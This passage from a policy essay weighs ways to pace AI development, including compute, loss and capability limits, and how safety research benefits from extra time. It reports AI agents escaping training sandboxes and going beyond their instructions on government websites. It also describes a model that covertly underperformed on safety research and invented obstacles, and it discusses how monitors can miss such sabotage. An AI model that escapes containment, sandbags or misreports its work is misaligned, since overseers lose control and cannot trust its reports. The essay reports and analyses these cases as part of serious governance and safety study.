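METR reached a different conclusion about Anthropic after a detailed investigation inside the company. It found that capability had grown about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR thinks AI's contribution to research and development (R&D) probably accounts for most of this speedup. It also saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration.

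Outsiders can check very little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR's judgment deserves some weight because METR saw material that nostalgebraist did not, but the published evidence is stronger on how large the speed-up is than on what caused it.

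The LessWrong user dprkay redrew the published graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that the scores also fit a one-time jump, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR had rejected a jump alone as the explanation. On dprkay's reading, growth would still have accelerated, but by less.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers would have to work to double the overall pace. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the removed evidence.

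Suppose better methods provide a share s of the growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps growing at its old rate. To double total growth, better methods must supply all of the increase as well as their original share, so they must improve 1 + 1/s times as fast. That is three times as fast if s is one half, and 2.5 times if s is two-thirds.

In Cotra's simple model, labour and compute for experiments are equally important for finding these methods, and the rate of discovery is

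R = √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays on its old path, tripling R takes nine times the labour. Because the size of the speed-up is uncertain, Cotra gives a range of four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits her estimate, though people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

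A tenfold increase in labour here means that each researcher gets ten days of work done in one. It doesn't mean hiring ten times as many people, who would get in each other's way.

Cotra's result depends heavily on the assumption about experiment compute. If Anthropic also had three times as much experiment compute as the old trend would have provided, tripling R would take only three times the labour. In a reply to METR's assessment, Tadepalli argues that growth in research compute explains more than half of the speed-up. Anthropic could settle much of this disagreement by publishing how much compute its researchers used for experiments in each of the past three years.

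Google DeepMind's experience also suggests that AI labour doesn't translate directly into faster progress. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up in its own AI development, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its researchers may have been waiting for experiments to finish, or spending the time they saved on checking the code. A month later, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, told an interviewer that AI's help in building its successors had been a major factor in the company's recent gains. AI's contribution may have grown in those few weeks, or he may have been applying a looser standard than the October report did. Companies measure the effect of AI on their research in different ways, so a difference between Anthropic and Google DeepMind could come from the measurements as well as the research.

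## What the trends imply, and what a limit could be set on

Loss curves and time horizons describe what developers have built, and nobody can work out from them alone what developers ought to do next. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained about writers who slide from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step. People who argue from AI trends often do the same. Two people who agree that time horizons double every 3.6 months can still disagree about whether to stop because the danger is growing so fast or hurry because cures for diseases are so close. Their disagreement is about values, or about facts that aren't on the graph, such as how quickly safety research is advancing.

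### "It is coming anyway, so restraint is pointless"

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In *The Future of AI Is Already Written* (2025), they argue that physics and economics largely determine the order in which people discover technologies, and that people have little power to choose among them. Their evidence includes inventions that several people made independently at about the same time, and civilisations that developed similar institutions without contact. They conclude that full automation is inevitable, and that people can only decide whether to hasten it or leave it to others.

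Restraint can be worthwhile even if it only delays superintelligence, because a delay can make the launch much safer. In other cases, hardly anyone thinks that delaying something is worthless unless you can prevent it for ever. Medicine is useful, for example, even though every patient eventually dies. Bostrom and Carlsmith both hope for superintelligence in the end, and their arguments are about when it should arrive.

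A stronger version of the argument is that nobody can change the date either. Growth curves can't establish this, because they cover a period when companies were investing enormous sums. But they do provide some evidence for it, since OpenAI's models kept getting more capable during the years when its pretraining loss barely changed. So blocking one route to greater capability may achieve little if others stay open.

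Simultaneous invention also gives Mechanize's founders less support than they need. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain developed the jet engine independently in the 1930s, so the world would have had jets even if Whittle had given up. A company that alone refuses to build a technology should likewise expect others to build it. Governments acting together are in a different position, and Grace's examples show that societies have sometimes held back valuable technologies for decades. A defender of Mechanize can reply that AI is worth far more than any of those technologies. That is a good reason to expect restraint to be difficult, but it doesn't show that restraint is pointless.

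### "Returns are diminishing, so limits are needless"

In late 2024, headlines said that scaling was dead because companies were getting too little from larger pretraining runs. The disappointing reception of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm this. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) was more cautious, noting that GPT-4.5 was substantially better than OpenAI's other models in many respects and that OpenAI probably hadn't applied reinforcement learning to it very effectively.

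The factual premise is partly true, because under the scaling laws each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. But progress per year also depends on how fast developers add compute and improve their methods. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876, and by November 2026 OpenAI had an unreleased model at 0.732. Anthropic's loss, which it measures differently, stayed at 0.279 for three successive models from June 2024 to February 2025 and had fallen to 0.225 by November 2026. These figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the data that Kaplan published. Anyone who concluded in early 2025 that pretraining could no longer improve models was proved wrong within about a year.

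Even if progress had slowed, it would not follow that limits are unnecessary, because capability could still become dangerous before it levels off. Someone who thinks a slightly better version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could cause a catastrophe will want limits even if only slight improvements remain.

A confident sceptic also has little reason to oppose a limit set well above today's models. If no AI system will ever be able to take over a power grid, the only loss from banning systems that can is the time and money spent on testing. The sceptic can only object that testing is expensive, or that governments will tighten the limit later.

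### "Progress is accelerating, so limits are urgent"

The evidence that progress has accelerated is good, at least for 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. The sharper break in OpenAI's loss in early 2026 is harder to interpret, because the company may have been using up a backlog of improvements.

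Faster progress is more dangerous only if safety work and public institutions don't speed up as well. If AI doubled the speed of both capability and safety research, developers would have done as much safety research by each level of capability as before, in half the time. Governments would still have less time to react. The argument for limits also assumes that this danger outweighs the benefits of faster progress. Andreessen could cite the same acceleration to argue that each month of delay now holds back more medical progress than it used to.

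Acceleration more clearly supports deciding early. Suppose a legislature takes 18 months to turn a proposal into a working rule. If the best models gain 14 points a year on a capability index, they will have gained 21 points by the time the rule takes effect, about the gap between GPT-4o and o3. If the rate of progress doubles, they will have gained 42. So even someone who doesn't want a limit yet has a reason to work out what it would look like. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to carry it out. He expects governments to try it anyway, and to choose a flawed version if nobody has developed a better one.

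### Why abilities are harder to predict than loss

A limit fixed in advance has to be stated as a number, but the numbers researchers can predict best are not the ones people care about most. Loss follows a smooth curve because it averages over so many tokens, even though a new model improves a lot on some tokens and hardly at all on others.

The success rate on a long task can rise much more suddenly, because small gains in reliability compound. If breaking into a computer network takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins the attempt, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in about 1% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds in 12%, and at 97% in 54%. Someone who tracked only successful break-ins would see almost none for a long time and then a rapid rise. Researchers could predict the rise if they knew how reliability at each step depends on loss, but they rarely know this,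 and reinforcement learning can change the relationship.

Among Anthropic's own models, a lower loss does not always come with a higher score on the company's capability index. An internal model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a lower index score (175.8 against 177.4).

Forecasters do better when a test already exists and models can already do part of it. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six forecasting methods. Some predicted test scores directly from compute or a model's release date, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and derived the score from it. The researchers predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and the best models solved about 81%.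 They predicted only 54% for agents whose developers had made little effort to get the most out of the model, so a forecast has to account for how people will use a model as well as how they train it.

No such method works for a dangerous ability that nobody has thought to test. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, but he can't say which ones. A legislator who sets a limit today is therefore guessing what the permitted models will be able to do. A strict limit leaves a margin for error but also blocks harmless models. Regular reviews can correct a bad guess if they happen before developers reach the limit.

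### Training compute

Compute is the easiest quantity to limit, because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts. Several laws already use it to decide which models need extra precautions, but not to forbid any. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations.

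According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were below 10²⁶, so most seem to fall outside the two American definitions. Their exact legal status depends on how Anthropic counts the later stages of training. If even one of its models exceeds the threshold, Anthropic is still a "frontier developer" in California, but the law requires a report only for each new frontier model, so Anthropic wouldn't have to publish one for a smaller model. It is unclear whether these Claude models exceed the European threshold, because Kaplan gives no exact figures. Anthropic has been asking lawmakers since June to lower the American threshold to 10²⁵, according to 机器之心.

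The European law handles this problem better. It lets the European Commission change the threshold as training methods improve, and apply the stricter rules to an unusually capable model below the threshold.

An actual cap of 10²⁶ operations would become weaker every year. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of six each year, then after two years a developer could use 10²⁶ operations to build what once took 36 times as many, or 3.6 × 10²⁷. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run or slowing its research.

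To hold capability constant, a government would have to divide the cap by six each year. After two years the cap would be about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than DeepSeek used for R1, and after four years it would be under 10²³. Many more organisations can afford runs of that size, so the government would have to supervise a growing number of them. It would also need to know the rate of improvement. If the true rate were threefold, the correct cap after two years would be 1.1 × 10²⁵, four times as high.

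A cap on training compute also does not cover computation after training. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that governments were writing laws on the assumption that more advanced AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason for longer in use. Compute thresholds are therefore more useful for deciding which models to examine than which to forbid.

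### Pretraining loss

A limit on pretraining loss covers better methods as well as larger runs, so a developer can't get around it just by using its chips more efficiently. This is the main advantage of the shared limits that Pachocki proposed, which would hold until developers reached a safety milestone, such as monitors catching 99% of planted sabotage attempts. Pachocki also likes loss because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, and because it doesn't top out the way scores on ordinary tests do.

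If the limit were 0.70 on OpenAI's test, falling from 0.732 in November to 0.70 would take OpenAI about eleven weeks at the rate of improvement since February, but almost a year and a half at the earlier rate. How soon the limit would constrain OpenAI therefore depends on whether the recent acceleration lasts.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) summarises several problems that Pachocki acknowledges. One is that companies' losses are hard to compare. Anthropic's 0.225 and OpenAI's 0.732 come from different tests, so no single number could limit both companies today. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test. The third party would have to keep the test's text secret so that nobody trained on it, and average the loss over characters rather than tokens, because companies split text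 into tokens differently.

Kaplan supports using loss for research and forecasting, but he objects to using it as a limit for three reasons. The most straightforward is that loss doesn't reflect progress from reinforcement learning. The table uses scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), another Chinese report on Kaplan's essay, gives the same scores.

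| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Larsen and colleagues similarly worry that today's base models may already be good enough for developers to create a superhuman AI researcher through later training alone, and that this researcher could then build even more capable systems despite the limit.

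Kaplan also thinks developers could easily make their loss look worse than it should, for example by changing how they end a pretraining run or by training the model partly for something other than predicting the next token. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so this would hardly affect a company's income.

Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Because it gives Z a probability of zero, its loss is infinite if the test contains a single Z, although the model is almost as useful as before. Auditors would notice that, but smaller distortions are enough to hide a gain in capability. If a developer halved the probability of the correct token in one case out of twenty, the loss would rise by 0.05 × ln 2, or about 0.035, which is more than the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra, at 0.761, and OpenAI's stronger internal model. To detect this, auditors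 would need to inspect the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether the loss quickly falls again.

Kaplan's other objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and a mistake in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to cheat. He supports this with misalignment scores for four recent models that went through later training at about the same time. Lower scores are better, and they fall as the base model gets stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

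This evidence is quite weak, as Kaplan partly acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was the most likely of the four to recognise that it was in a test, which may be why it behaved better. The comparison also doesn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning. A better experiment would compare two equally capable models, one with a strong base and light reinforcement learning and the other with a weak base and heavy reinforcement learning. Stronger base models also have a disadvantage, because they can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which gives monitors less to read. Kaplan replies that the monitors can use stronger models too.

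Larsen and colleagues conclude that the proposal is good but not the best available. They think its gaps are reasons to add other limits, and that companies and auditors could improve a flawed standard once it existed. They would like the proposal much more if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods, because otherwise companies could keep discovering new methods and apply them all at once when the limit ended.

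### The share of compute spent on capability research

A rule could limit AI research itself instead of the models it produces. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly publish how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and move some of that computing power from capability research to other work. They illustrate the proposal with an imaginary company.

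| Use of computing power | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results used in training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers otherwise | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to 66% without pacing and 20% with it. The company would keep all its chips and could sell much more of their output to customers, so it might find this rule easier to accept than a ban on larger models. Unlike a cap on training runs, the rule also slows the search for better methods.

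By a rough estimate from Cotra's simple model, cutting experiment compute from 66% to 20% while labour stays the same would slow discovery by a factor of √3.3, or about 1.8. If AI systems do most of the labour and run on the same chips, both inputs shrink and the factor is closer to 3.3. In a blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid growth driven by AI improving AI) by about a year. They don't think a year would be enough, and would use it to set up stronger rules.

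A fixed share also becomes less restrictive as companies buy more chips. If a company's total computing power doubled every year, 20% of it would equal the original 66% after about 21 months. A government that wanted the slowdown to last would have to keep reducing the share or limit the absolute amount.

The rule depends on what counts as capability research. Dean and Larsen include any computation that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Experimenting with algorithms, generating and filtering training data, and using AI internally to help with either would all count. But they acknowledge that the boundary is hard to define precisely. For example, training a model to admit when it has failed at a task makes it more honest, but also makes it a better research assistant, because people waste less time on results that don't work.

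The simplest solution is to count everything an AI company does toward the limit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, reject this because they want companies to be able to use the rest of their computing power for safety, and because they want outsiders to have access to the models, which spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss work that speeds up progress, and they don't worry much about activities that use little computing power. Under their approach, the honesty project would probably count against the limit, so the rule would slow some useful safety research.

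Companies could also misreport without exactly lying. A manager under pressure might describe a borderline project as product development, or buy experiments from an outside firm whose chips don't appear in the accounts. Dean and Larsen want each company to log every job's owner, code and data, and to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it didn't count as capability research. They think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

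### Measured ability

Testing what a finished model can do comes closest to measuring the danger. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, describes several kinds of test in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. The one that takes the fewest resources compares a new model with an older one already known to be safe enough. If, for instance, the new model does consistently worse on biology questions, it probably adds little to the risk of biological weapons.

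If it does better, testers can check whether the model removes a particular obstacle that stops most people from causing harm, such as a lack of laboratory skills. They can also safely simulate a large part of an attack, for example by giving some beginners access to the model and comparing how often they succeed with how often beginners without it do. These trials provide the most direct evidence but need many participants. If 6 out of 20 people succeed with the model and 2 out of 20 without it, that is weak evidence that the model is dangerous, because a difference at least that large would occur by chance almost a quarter of the time.

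Ordinary tests also become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, an exam covering many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Scores then levelled off at around 90%, and the newsletter Understanding AI explains that no model can legitimately score much above 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A limit set at 95% on MMLU would therefore never have taken effect. An index that keeps adding harder tests avoids this problem, but Kinniment and colleagues find that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

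Kaplan points out that a company has less reason to fake a low ability score than a poor pretraining loss, because it would have to sell a worse product or lie about it. The model itself may be the bigger problem, since it can refuse to answer dangerous questions or deliberately do badly on a test. A low score is therefore good evidence of low ability only if testers have made a serious effort to bring out the model's full ability, which gets harder as models become better at recognising tests.

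Capability indices are also imprecise. The Epoch index's margin of error equals about eleven weeks of progress. A company whose model scored just above a limit could easily argue for another test, and a cautious regulator would have to set the limit at least a few points below the level it feared.

The greatest weakness of ability limits is that most of these tests need a model that already exists, which someone could steal or its developer could use to build the next one. Kaplan therefore wants developers to track pretraining loss as an early warning, then test for general ability, skill at evading monitors and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Combining these measures seems more sensible than relying on any one number, but developers and governments would still have to decide which result should stop work when the measures disagree.

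They would also have to test models that companies never release. In November Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, 6.9 points above its best released model, Fable 5.2, a gap equal to about six months of progress at the recent rate. A rule that applied only at release would have left Anthropic free to use the stronger model for AI research, where it could do the most to speed up the next generation.

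## Whether extra time makes AI safer

All of these limits would mainly provide more time, and how much that time helps depends on how quickly safety research lowers the risk. Bostrom and Carlsmith both had to guess this rate, which appears as k in the waiting rule. If the risk of extinction starts at 50%, two extra years reduce it to 49% when k is 0.01, to 41% when k is 0.1 and to 18% when k is 0.5.

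### What researchers can learn from the models they have

In 2023 Nora Belrose, a researcher at the nonprofit EleutherAI, argued that a pause in AI development would make safety research worse. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they build it, see how it fails and correct it. A pause would have confined researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well. She cited the years before GPT-3's release in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. She thought their theory and toy experiments had helped very little and might have been harmful. She also considered alignment and capability research almost inseparable, since the methods that made models obedient also made them useful.

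The comparison with the years before 2020 is imperfect because researchers then had no capable language models, whereas researchers in a pause would keep the ones they had. What they could learn would depend on how capable AI was when the pause began.

Amodei agrees that slowing down made little sense in 2023, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk a lot, but hasn't said by how much. If two years would halve it, k is about 0.35. With Bostrom's death rates, the best wait is then about 15 months, close to what Amodei wants, if the starting risk is 10%, but almost six years if it is 50%. So someone who shares his optimism about research but thinks the danger is greater should want a longer delay than he does.

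OpenAI's experience with a model trained to work on hard problems for long periods supports Amodei's view. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that the model's persistence gave it more chances to act in unwanted ways. The limited number of employees who used it saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests based on what it learned. A weaker model that gave up sooner would probably not have revealed these failures.

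But a pessimist can point out that the tests missed these failures. If tests designed for weaker models also miss the failures of a superintelligence, nobody may be able to pause access afterwards. Soares has compared building advanced AI to launching a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch. He and Yudkowsky doubt that a year or two of research with present methods would change the odds much, so they want a far longer halt and better researchers.

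In Bostrom's model, slow safety research often favours launching immediately. But *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also mentions an extreme case, in which the starting risk is very high and research barely reduces it, where the best choice is never to launch. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think doom is almost certain, hold a view close to that case.

Belrose was more hopeful because developers have full access to a model's weights, whereas nobody has such access to the connections in a human brain. She argued that the training algorithm acts on everything inside the network, so if a model were secretly planning to kill people, training would almost certainly make the plan less likely. This depends on models without such plans getting better scores in training. If a model with bad aims behaves just as well in training as one with good aims, the scores will not favor the one with good aims.

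### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August 2026, in response to the attack on Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model at this level as able to find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

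OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). During that time, its engineers strengthened the models' training environments and tested those environments by attacking them. They also extended monitoring, which had concentrated on the work OpenAI thought riskiest. In the new system, small detectors read a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a critical alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

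OpenAI's monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it covers. The pause lasted two weeks, about 4% of a year, so the ongoing monitoring may well slow OpenAI's work more than the pause did. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered evidence of alignment from smaller ones.

Part of the monitoring relies on the reasoning that models write down before they act. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research at Anthropic and elsewhere that found this reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real aims. Pachocki said OpenAI had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to lie in this reasoning.

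The second pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September OpenAI was training an agent on search tasks, using a stored copy of the web instead of the live internet. The agent found a gap in the filtering of domain-name lookups, the requests that turn web addresses into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as saying its safety case had assumed this was impossible. OpenAI stopped that training run, and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

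OpenAI made the wider pause public on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, and said it expected to "hit pause" again. During the pause, OpenAI closed the gap with controls in two independent layers and published early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. Training resumed on 1 October with no internet access. By November, OpenAI also had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing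 frontier AI risk* sets out these safeguards.

Detection seems to have improved a great deal between the two incidents. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI failed for months to notice the message board its agents were using. In September, the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and reviewers received it three minutes later, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report. An unexpected internet connection may be easier to spot than a message board, so the comparison may exaggerate the improvement somewhat.

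Containment improved less. In August, OpenAI was still introducing new controls, which it said were designed so that compromising one program or service wouldn't be enough to reach the internet. A month later, a single gap in the filtering let an agent out. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system three weeks after training resumed.

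The September agent's training already penalised attempts to escape. That is some evidence against Belrose's confidence in training, though the penalty might have worked if the run had continued. OpenAI decided to begin a new run with more alignment work instead of restarting the old one.

Both of OpenAI's pauses served mainly to stop dangerous work until engineers had made the surroundings safer, and a few weeks can be enough for useful repairs like these. Amodei hopes that a year or two would also change how models are inclined to behave. The pauses are weak evidence about whether it would, because researchers need months to develop a new alignment method, train models with it and find out whether it works.

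### How far alignment training carries over

Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so they need training whose effects carry over to new ones. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. In one experiment, they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, and its rate of misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test in which the model itself faced fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped, as did training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should act and why.

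The researchers also trained a model directly on cases similar to the test. Its score on that test improved, but it did no better in separate audits. A company that looked only at the test would have overestimated its progress.

In December, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey was describing a common problem, which is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues finding some methods that generalized in their experiments. But Lindsey wrote seven months later at the same company, so those methods evidently hadn't solved the problem.

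If researchers could read a model's aims directly, they would depend less on such tests. In an earlier essay, Amodei compared this goal to a highly accurate MRI scan of a model. He thought that recent breakthroughs had given researchers a real chance of reaching it, but that AI as a whole was further ahead and advancing very quickly.

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly says that recent gains in capability have outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems. This gap supports slowing down if those practices would keep improving in the meantime. It doesn't show how quickly they would improve, or whether better practices would be enough to manage the risks of superintelligence.

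### AI as a safety researcher

Many people who hope for fast safety progress expect AI to do most of the research. Carlsmith considers human alignment researchers "too scarce and slow" and wants developers to focus on making automated researchers safe.

Automation could make each month of delay worth much more. Suppose AI lets every safety researcher do ten days' work in one day. If progress depended only on labour, a three-month delay would be worth two and a half years of research at the old speed. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. If Cotra's model of capability research applies to safety research too, ten times the labour speeds up discovery by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, so the three-month delay would be worth about nine and a half months of research at the old speed.

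A slowdown could also free computing power for safety. In Dean and Larsen's imaginary company, the share of computing power for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%, a 2.75-fold increase. Combined with ten times the labour, this makes research about 5.2 times as fast (√(10 × 2.75)), so three months produce as much research as almost 16 months did before. On these assumptions, it would be a mistake to use up a politically difficult pause before AI could do much of the research, unless current models were already too dangerous.

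Developers need capable systems to do safety research, but they have to trust those systems before the research is finished. The same systems can also speed up capability research. Pachocki said in September that laboratories may need to slow down as automated research advances and monitoring becomes less reliable (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*).

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) gives a worrying example. After staff noticed GPT-6 Astra abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles, researchers gave it matched coding tasks described as either safety research or capability research. It completed about 16% of the graded items when they called the work capability research, but only about 10% when they called it safety research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

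The gap grew during reinforcement learning, though OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some tasks involved work such as teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. But GPT-6 Astra did worse work without saying so, and the company's monitors mostly missed it.

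If real research showed the same gap, a developer would need about 1.6 times as much AI labour to do the same amount of safety work. That would be expensive but manageable. False reports are a more serious problem. If an AI researcher claims that a promising method failed, its human colleagues may abandon the method and never learn that it worked.

People can often check capability research by looking at a benchmark score or a program's speed. A proposal for controlling a superintelligence is harder to check, because nobody can safely try it on one. Models have also designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. AI may therefore speed up the easily verified parts of safety research, such as finding security flaws, much more than the parts that require judgment.

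Developers can check for poor work by including tasks whose answers they already know, or by giving the same task to several models that can't communicate. OpenAI's comparison is another such check, because a model that treats all research alike should do equally well under both descriptions. These checks become less reliable if a model can tell which tasks are tests.

Carlsmith thinks the attempt is worthwhile even for someone who expects alignment to be difficult. Developers could start by aligning a system about as capable as a good human researcher, rather than a superintelligence, while limiting its access and checking its work closely. Scher and colleagues worry that such a system would be too weak. So far, researchers have shown only that AI can help with some safety work.

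### Measuring safety progress

Nobody has a good measure of how fast safety is improving. The ideal measure would track how much the probability of a system causing a catastrophe falls each year, with capability held fixed. Otherwise, the greater dangers of stronger models could hide improvements in safety methods. But nobody can observe the probability of an event that has never happened, and waiting for a catastrophe would defeat the purpose of measuring safety.

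Incident counts are a poor measure of safety. After a broad review of its agents' activity, OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by the agents. That number depends on how thoroughly the company looked as well as how badly the agents behaved, so a company that stopped looking would report fewer incidents and appear safer.

Serious failures can also be too rare to measure easily. In August, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented the misaligned behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Yet according to 北京商报, Anthropic's review of more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs that summer found three incidents in which Claude models got out of the test environment because of badly configured networks. Two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

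Three incidents in 141,000 runs is a rate of one in 47,000. To show that it had at least halved this rate, a developer would need about 282,000 independent runs without a failure, because zero failures in n runs gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. That many runs is practical for short tests, but hardly for projects that take an agent weeks. And since faulty networks contributed to these incidents, a lower rate might mean only that engineers had configured the networks properly.

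Pachocki's suggested milestone, that monitors should catch 99% of planted sabotage attempts, is easier to measure. Testers know how many attempts they planted, so they can calculate the share that the monitors miss. But the test includes only attempts that people or models came up with, and a more capable model might find methods that nobody had tried. The figure also measures only how well developers can detect bad behaviour, so a model could become harder to trust while the monitors improved.

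A better test of alignment methods would start with one base model and train separate copies with the methods available in successive years. Outside testers would then put each copy in situations the developers had never seen and record how often it did something seriously wrong. Because every copy would have the same pretraining, a falling rate of misbehaviour would mostly reflect better alignment methods. Testers would still have to check that no copy had become less capable or better at recognising tests. Kutasov and colleagues took a small step in this direction by comparing several kinds of training on existing models and using audits separate from the main test.

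Even a clear improvement on one base model might not carry over to a stronger one. OpenAI admits in its guidelines that each new level of capability adds complexity, which makes it hard for a safety case to be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Researchers could address part of this problem by predicting how well a method will work on the next model before they test it. If their predictions were usually right, people would have some reason to trust a forecast of what another year of research would achieve, but if they kept failing, the values of k in the timing models would remain guesses.

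## Whether a slowdown would hold among rivals

An extra year of safety research does little good if a rival uses the year to build the dangerous system. So some people who think everyone would be safer if everyone slowed down still want their own country to go as fast as it can. Whether this makes sense depends on what each side would gain by racing and what it believes about the other.

### Two kinds of race

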